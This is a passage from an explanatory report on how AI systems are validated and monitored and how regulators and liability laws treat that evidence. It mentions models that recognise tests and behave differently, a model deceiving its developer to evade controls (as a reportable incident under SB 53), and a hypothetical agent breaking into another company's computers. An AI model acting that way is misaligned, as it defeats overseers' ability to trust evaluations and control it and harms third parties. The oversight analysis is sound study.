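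Many more organizations should use this method, because it finds omissions, the errors that reviewers of AI output are worst at noticing. A hospital could have radiologists reread a random sample of the scans its software had cleared, mixed with other scans so that the radiologists didn't know which ones had been cleared. A company whose fraud monitor catches only 40% of illegal kickbacks could discover this by investigating a sample of the payments the monitor had passed.

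### What 300 clean tests prove

Many validation reports announce that a system made no errors in testing. How much that proves depends largely on the number of tests. Suppose the clinic tries its dosing software on 300 past cases, and a pharmacist finds no dangerous doses. If the software really made a dangerous suggestion in a fraction p of cases, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

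(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

A system with a higher failure rate would have been unlikely to pass. For *n* tests, the bound is about 3/*n*, the same rule of thumb applied to Pieces's hallucination rate and the lawyer's contract summaries.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
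| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Three hundred tests without a failure cannot rule out 1,000 dangerous doses in 100,000 uses, though the software may be much better than that bound and may never fail. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even this modest conclusion depends on several assumptions, and an opposing expert would probably attack them before the arithmetic:

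- **The tests are independent.** If the 300 cases are really ten patients with 30 rewordings each, they may be worth little more than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%.
- **The test cases are a random sample of future uses.** If one patient in 1,000 has kidney failure, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them. The bound still holds for patients overall, but it tells the clinic nothing about that group. The clinic has to test such patients separately.
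- **The system stays the same.** A new model, different instructions or a new database can make the result out of date.
- **The system behaves the same way in tests and in use.** This was a safe assumption for older software, but is less safe for models that can recognise a test.
- **The pharmacist notices every failure.** If the pharmacist would spot only half of the dangerous doses, the bound doubles to about 2%.
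- **The clinic reports every test and fixed the number in advance.** Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions on separate sets of 300 cases, and each version really fails 1% of the time. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version passes without a failure. Correcting the errors and rerunning the same 300 cases is no better.
- **Nobody is trying to make the system fail.** A random sample says little about a user who searches deliberately for the one request that produces a dangerous answer.

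The number of tests a clinic needs also depends on how it will use the result. At the earlier figures of £4 for a pharmacist's check and £40,000 for a dangerous dose, the check is worthwhile under Learned Hand's formula if more than one dose in 10,000 is dangerous. The clinic would need about 30,000 clean tests to bring the upper bound down to that level. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities and need not require 95% confidence, which is a statistical convention. But with only 300 clean tests, the clinic would struggle to justify dropping the pharmacist's check, even though it would have a reasonable case for using the software.

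## What regulators ask for before and after deployment

A clinic that wants to know whether 300 clean tests are enough will rarely find the answer in a regulator's rules. Regulators mostly list the kinds of evidence an organisation should have and leave it to choose the numbers. The rules can still matter in a negligence case, because a court may treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful organisation does, even if the regulator cannot enforce it. Four sets of rules give quite different answers to the same questions:

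| | US banks | US medical devices | EU drug manufacturing (draft Annex 22) | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets tested | The design and predictions of important statistical models | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Performance on independent test data | Performance and risks for the intended purpose |
| Who tests it | The bank, or someone it hires | The device's manufacturer, with official review | The drug manufacturer | The developer, sometimes with an outside body |
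| Against what threshold | The bank's own | Usually equivalence to a device already on sale | At least as good as the process it replaces | Thresholds the developer sets in advance |
| What they watch afterwards | Predictions against real outcomes | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Performance and changes in the inputs | Performance in use and serious incidents |

### Banks and SR 26-2

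American bank regulators have asked for model validation for longer than most regulators. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on the harm a bank can suffer when its models are wrong or its staff misuse them. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

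A typical bank model estimates how likely each borrower is to default. Validators first check the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and choice of data suit its purpose. If the theory behind the model is hard to assess, the bank can compare the model's results with another model's or use tools that show which inputs drive the results.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, and 320 of them default. If borrowers default independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the 120 extra defaults probably have another cause, such as a flaw in the model or a recession that hit everyone at once. The bank decides in advance how large a gap should lead it to adjust or rebuild the model.

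Banks eventually learn whether the people they lent to repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A model could therefore wrongly reject thousands of reliable applicants without the errors showing up in repayment data.

In ongoing monitoring, the bank continues the comparison as its products, customers and markets change. A model that a bank validated on homeowners may do badly when the bank starts lending to students. The agencies also warn that a sound model can be risky if staff use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, which was the problem with the $55 calculation at Trans Union.

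The agencies expect "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but an analyst who finds a serious flaw may achieve little if they report to the person who built the model.

Banks should also validate vendors' models, even though the vendor may keep its code and data secret. They should understand how the product works and what data went into it, then monitor its results. A bank that buys a model still needs evidence about it, just as an employer that buys a hiring test does under the Uniform Guidelines. The agencies also want banks to consider the risks that arise when several models share data or assumptions. This is sensible for AI because a bank's fraud filter and customer chatbot may run on the same underlying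 model and fail together.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the old guidance with the new:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Broad enough to cover many simple tools | Only complex methods, not spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
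| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on their pay | Enough to stay objective |
| Board's role | Approve the policies every year | No specific duties |
| Vendor models | Obtain the vendor's development evidence and plan for losing the product | Understand and monitor the product; no mention of contingency plans |

Some of this loosening is reasonable. A stable mortgage model may not need a review every year, while a model used on new kinds of customers may need one every month. Dropping the contingency plans is harder to defend for AI, because vendors often retire models at short notice.

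SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable. The agencies write that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they reserve in a footnote their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that ignores the guidance therefore risks action from regulators mainly if its models cause serious problems. If a customer sued over a faulty credit decision, the bank could argue that its regulators treat these practices as optional, and the customer's lawyer would answer that the same regulators describe them as sound practice.

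### What happened to generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems. It is odd that the detailed guidance covers a fairly simple formula for credit card limits but not an agent that can move customers' money.

A speech on 1 May, published by the Federal Reserve (2026), gave as one reason for the change that supervisors had gradually expanded the scope of the old guidance. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly but objects that nothing replaced it. When agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The article also notes that the Government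 Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance. That does not make such guidance binding, because the relevant statute defines "rule" very broadly. But the author is probably right that examiners will ask banks how they test their agents, whatever SR 26-2 leaves out.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have published it.

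By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine inspections (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). That month, the federal agencies also asked for comments on proposed guidance about banks' suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Meanwhile, state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite course from the agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

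*Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) announces the most substantial result so far, a framework that the OCC gave its examiners on 4 November. Despite the title, the framework covers ordinary chatbots, because the OCC now follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework starts from the same statutory definition as the redraft of Rule 707, and adds the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a human edited and approved it.

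The main idea of the OCC's supervisory framework is that controls should depend on what could go wrong and how much a system can do by itself, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank can then check whether the agent ever exceeds those limits.

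The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. The second arrangement requires a person who can intervene in practice, which is doubtful if an agent makes 200 payments a minute. Under the framework, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The framework usually uses the word "may", and Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations. Still, once an examiner has asked a bank about a control, the bank will find it difficult to claim later that it had never considered that control.

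### Medical software

Medical software can avoid federal review altogether if doctors do not have to rely on it too heavily. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. (The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, regulates drugs and medical devices.) To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

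1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition and is a device. The clinic's dosing software might qualify for the exclusion if it shows the reasons for each dose. The FDA would then not have reviewed the software's validation, so the clinic would have to get evidence of validation from the vendor or produce its own.

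The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under the new guidance, it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental. This one could still matter, because the developer will usually be the first to decide that no other option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one answer has less reason to think of another.

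Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its inputs and what it predicts. Software that estimates long-term heart risk from established data such as weight, blood pressure and smoking history can stay outside the device rules. It becomes a device if the developer adds unvalidated inputs or uses it to predict an imminent event, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. How much validation is enough remains unclear, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after revising the guidance.

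Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA guidance creates no enforceable duties, but the guidance interprets a statute that does. A developer that misjudges the fourth condition may be illegally selling an unauthorised device, whereas a bank that departs from SR 26-2 breaks no comparable law.

Manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device usually have to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Once the software is in use, they must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but a missed diagnosis rarely looks like a malfunction. If the software misses a tumour, staff may reasonably conclude that the tumour was hard to see and never report the software.

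The FDA's non-binding January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, also proposes a way to judge AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises the draft's definition of credibility as evidence-based trust in a model's performance for a particular "context of use". Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process in which a company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

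Risk here combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the draft's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, and it wants a model to select the participants who can go home after a dose without 24 hours of monitoring. If the model alone decides, its influence is high and an error could have severe consequences. The company could reduce the model's influence by requiring other evidence before sending anyone home.

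This approach is useful for any deployer because it treats validation and human review as parts of the same decision. If test results are disappointing, a company can collect more evidence, add safeguards, give the model a smaller role or stop using it. The draft sets no universal accuracy threshold, which is sensible because the consequences vary so much.

American hospitals have a separate duty under a federal civil rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210, whether or not their software is a medical device. Since May 2025, health providers that receive federal money have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify patient care tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. When it issued the rule, the health department said it would consider a provider's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its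 developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools.

A small clinic might therefore satisfy the duty by asking the vendor for a list of inputs, while a large hospital might have to compare error rates between groups of patients. The focus on inputs is a weakness. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used system that selected patients for extra care. It did not use race, but it estimated need from past health spending, which was lower for Black patients at the same level of illness. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients selected from about 18% to 47%. The rule's general ban on discrimination could cover such a system, but a hospital that only read the list of inputs would not have found the problem.

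### Drug factories and Annex 22

European regulators are much stricter about AI in drug factories. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules, covering AI in tasks that directly affect patient safety, drug quality or data integrity. For these tasks, the draft permits only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for them.

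Both Annex 22 and SR 26-2 put generative AI outside their main requirements. An American bank may use it with whatever controls the bank thinks suitable, whereas a European drug factory should keep it away from critical tasks. Staff at the factory may still use it for less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for the output. The European approach makes sense because tests predict a model's future behaviour better if the model never changes, but it could also exclude a more accurate system only because its answers vary slightly.

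The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose a factory wants a camera system to replace inspectors who check vials for glass particles by eye. If the inspectors find 85% of the defective vials, the system must find at least 85%. The factory therefore has to measure its inspectors' performance first. Many organisations that favour human review have never done this. If the inspectors perform poorly, matching them may be a low standard.

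Several other provisions deal with weaknesses that an expert could attack in court. The test data must represent the full range of conditions in the factory, and the developers must not have trained the model on it. People with access to the test data should generally not train the same model, so that a team cannot quietly adjust the model until it passes. If the model's confidence score for a vial is low, the system should mark the result as undecided.

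Factories then monitor the model's performance and its inputs. A new glass supplier could change the vials' colour, and the earlier test would no longer cover the camera's images even if the software stayed the same. If a factory has tested a model less thoroughly because a person reviews its output, it must keep records of those reviews. For critical tasks, the person may have to check every output. The American Bar Association makes a similar trade-off between testing and checking, but the draft is more specific about records.

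### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many industries and makes the developer, which it calls the provider, responsible for most of the testing. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or serves as a safety component in regulated products. Developers must test such systems before sale against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. Most developers then certify their own compliance, although many medical devices and some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body.

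Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A company that buys hiring software today can ask for the evidence the Act will require, but the vendor does not yet have to produce it.

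Deployers will have to follow the system's instructions, use suitable input data where they control it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. European banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by meeting the financial sector's governance rules, whereas SR 26-2 leaves such monitoring to each American bank's discretion.

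Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias by name, but making reviewers aware of it may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial showed it despite their AI training. The Act does not require deployers to test their reviewers with planted errors.

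The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions in policing and border control where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. *Cork v Smith* showed how important it is that the checks are separate.

After sale, developers must systematically collect data on how the system performs, including data from deployers. They must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread cases. Some US state laws on frontier AI also require incident reports. These reports are useful for harms that somebody notices, but an increase in small errors usually doesn't produce an incident.

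### Why monitoring needs so many reviews

Suppose a hospital's software for summarising patient records makes a significant error in 1% of summaries, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 2%. Clinicians review a random sample. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens (80% power). With p₀ as the old error rate and p₁ as the new one, a standard approximation gives the sample size:

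n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

n = ((1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14) ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 800

Among 800 summaries, the hospital would expect eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it raises the alarm at 13 or more errors, it will detect the rise about 81% of the time. The chance of a false alarm is about 6%, slightly above the target, because errors come in whole numbers.

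If the software writes 1,000 summaries a week and clinicians review 20 of them, collecting the sample of 800 takes 40 weeks. By then the higher error rate will have caused about 400 extra errors. Reviewing 200 a week would cut the delay to four weeks and the extra errors to about 40.

The sample grows quickly when errors are rare or the change is small:

| Change in the error rate | Outputs to review |
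|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 70 |
| 1% to 2% | About 800 |
| 1% to 1.5% | About 2,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 8,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, a change from 1% to 2% looks like a change from 0.5% to 1%, and the hospital needs about 1,600 reviews. Frequent testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on a new sample every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the software never changes.

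Checking the right group can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose the error rate stays at 1% for most patients but rises to 11% for the tenth of them whose notes are handwritten. The overall rate rises to 2%, which takes 800 random reviews to detect. If the hospital reviews handwritten notes separately and raises the alarm at two errors, about 30 reviews are enough. The hospital has to guess in advance which group to watch, and complaints and a vendor's honest description of weaknesses are most useful for making that guess.

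A hospital can get some warnings without using reviewers by tracking the length of its notes, how often doctors edit the summaries and how many summaries the software produces. The car auction business missed a warning of this kind, a drop in output. These figures show only that something has changed, so someone still has to check whether errors have increased.

### What a model update does to earlier tests

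An update to an AI system can make all this evidence out of date. Regulators agree that important changes need attention, but they differ on who decides which changes are important. Under SR 26-2, the frequency and scope of a model's changes affect how often a bank should validate it. The OCC suggests reconsidering an agent's permitted uses and risks after a "material change". Under draft Annex 22, a factory must justify any decision not to retest a changed model.

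Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices in December 2022. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the new version passes the agreed tests. For example, a manufacturer might get approval to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners, but not to make the software detect a different disease.

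Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Both rules let developers correct problems quickly while holding them to tests set in advance. They suit language models less well, because an update meant to improve a model's coding might also change how it summarises a patient's allergies, and nobody would have listed that in the plan.

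Earlier tests can still be useful after an update. A new version's failure rate cannot be higher than the old version's rate plus the share of outputs that changed, because any output that stayed the same is as right or wrong as before. Suppose the clinic tested its old dosing software on 3,000 cases without a failure, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. It then runs both versions on 3,000 new cases, and they give the same dose in every case. The share of changed doses is probably below 0.1% as well, so the new version's failure rate is probably below 0.2%. A computer can compare the doses, so a pharmacist needs to check only those that differ.

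The method requires access to both versions, and the new cases must resemble those the clinic will treat. It works well for doses but poorly for text, because two versions of a language model rarely word a summary the same way, even when they agree on the facts. For text, the clinic has to compare the facts or review new samples. If it reviews a separate sample from each version and wants to detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, it needs about 1,800 summaries from each. The total of about 3,600 is more than four times the original 800, because the clinic no longer knows the old error rate.

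## Safe harbours, presumptions of care and independent audits

A clinic that has paid for several thousand reviews will want to know what they are worth in court. In an ordinary negligence claim they are evidence of care, and a judge or jury decides how much weight to give them. A statute can promise more than that. A safe harbour protects from liability those who meet listed conditions, and a rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side disproves it. Legislators have tried several designs for AI:

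| Design | Example | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | A private body had certified the system | Defeats injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| Presumption of care | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, now repealed | The company did what the act required | The state has to show that the company was careless anyway |
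| Defence for violations a company finds itself | Texas's 2025 AI act | Testing or a suitable internal review uncovered the violation | The company avoids a penalty |
| Evidence only | SB 813, as enacted in 2026 | An audit followed an identified standard | The court can take the audit into account |
| Presumption of defect | The EU's new Product Liability Directive | The defendant withheld evidence, among other triggers | The defendant has to prove that the product was not defective |

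Someone who sues in negligence already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care changes very little if it disappears when the claimant produces contrary evidence. It helps the defendant more if only strong evidence can overcome it.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that carried out the act's specific duties would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. For most deployers, those duties included a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment. A separate defence covered companies that found and fixed a violation themselves, provided they also followed a recognised standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),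 a US government agency. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so neither the presumption nor the defence was designed for a private negligence suit.

No company ever used them, because Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act would have taken effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says it also drops the protection for companies that follow NIST's framework. The presumption had little purpose without the duty. The new law focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

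The replacement also changes how companies share liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes a move from joint and several liability to comparative fault. If an employer is 70% to blame and the developer 30%, each now pays its own share, whereas under the old rule a claimant could collect the full amount from either company. Companies cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin expects businesses to keep using governance standards to demonstrate reasonable care, so NIST's framework may still serve as ordinary evidence in Colorado.

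Texas's act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause listed harms, such as unlawful discrimination or self-harm. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it protects defendants who "discover a violation … through testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Adversarial and red-team tests are deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. The act also mentions substantial compliance with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one.

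The defence applies only if the company discovered the violation, so following the NIST framework is not enough on its own, though lawyers often summarise the clause that way. The framework matters only if the company discovered the violation through an internal review. A company that found it by red-teaming does not need to have followed the framework.

Rewarding companies for finding their own violations is sensible, but it has limited use in a law about intentional harm, because a company that set out to discriminate is unlikely to discover this by testing. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act. A patient suing over an overdose caused by carelessness would bring a negligence claim, and the defence does not apply to those claims.

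NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets no maximum error rate and leaves numerical thresholds to the organisations that use it. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends that organisations choose suitable metrics and document a system's limits.

### SB 813 and private certification

SB 813 was originally much more generous to developers. California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing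 from the company or the developer.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Consumer lawyers objected that courts could already treat compliance with a good private standard as evidence of care, and that a bad standard should not deprive injured people of their claims.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Claimants already need evidence of carelessness to win a negligence case, so this amendment removed most of the developers' protection. Later versions of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped the presumption too.

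Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit's adherence to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

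A competent audit would usually be relevant evidence even without this rule, so developers gain little except some confidence that a judge will consider it. The rule also doesn't require the audit's findings to be favourable. A claimant could presumably use a critical report against the developer, which may make some companies hesitate to order one.

### The EU's presumptions of defect

The EU has taken a different approach, which puts defendants at a disadvantage if they withhold evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. A validation report therefore can't excuse a manufacturer from liability for a defective product, though it may help show that the product was not defective.

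The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
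3. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a similar rule had applied in the Horizon disputes, withholding Fujitsu's Known Error Log would have hurt the Post Office's case instead of helping it.

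The disclosure rule does not help a claimant when the developer never tested its system, because there are no results to withhold. The claimant would have to rely on the presumptions for breaches and difficult cases. Many of the EU AI Act's testing duties do not apply yet, so for now a claimant may have trouble pointing to a breach unless the product, such as a medical device, already has its own safety rules.

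Developers can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence depends on what was discoverable rather than what the developer knew, so a company that ignored published research about a failure could not use it.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Someone rejected for a job by biased software would have to claim under another law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help claimants in AI negligence cases but withdrew it in 2025.

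### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most advanced models and mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a clinic's dosing error would be far too small to qualify.

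DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar. The developers they cover must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish transparency reports about their models;
- send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

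Illinois places its heaviest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). A developer that built an equally capable model with less computation could fall outside the law.

None of these laws specifies a test or pass mark. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how they assess them. SB 53 does make one alignment-relevant failure a reportable incident: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception. The exception encourages developers to run these evaluations, since finding deception in one does not by itself trigger an incident report, but it also means officials may not hear about the result.

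Only Illinois requires audits, and from 1 January 2028 large developers there must hire an independent third party to carry one out every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists what the auditor's report must contain, including whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

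Such an audit mostly checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. It does not directly establish that the model is safe, and a developer with modest commitments may pass more easily than one that set itself demanding tests and missed a few. Still, a yearly check by an outsider makes it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and ignore it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required similar audits, but legislators removed the requirement.

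None of the three laws gives compliant developers a defence to negligence claims or gives injured members of the public a new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, and a negligence claim after a serious accident could cost far more.

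The documents may still matter in such a claim. A published framework records which precautions the developer thought necessary. If the developer skipped one and someone was harmed as a result, the claimant's lawyer would quote the framework, much as the judge in *Withers* used a law firm's policy on checking AI output. Many American courts also treat breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, if the breach caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Compliance helps the defendant less, because courts usually regard statutory requirements as a minimum.

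### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three members of the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November 2026, could go considerably further on liability. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, with civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger protections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

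One example is an agent that breaks into another company's computers while carrying out a harmless instruction. If the final bill makes the developer liable even if it was careful, test results would not be a defence, but the developer would have a strong reason to find the problem before release. If claimants must still prove carelessness, the provision may add much less. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

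An earlier Senate bill, the RISE Act, offered developers protection from lawsuits if they published their evaluation methods, performance metrics and known failure modes, and updated these documents within 30 days of a new version or newly discovered flaw. Developers would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly, and doctors and lawyers would remain responsible to their patients and clients, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

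The 30-day rule is a good answer to outdated tests, but disclosure alone does not make a product better. A developer could publish a high error rate and keep its protection, leaving doctors liable, the outcome the Medical Protection Society fears.

### Do safe harbours improve safety?

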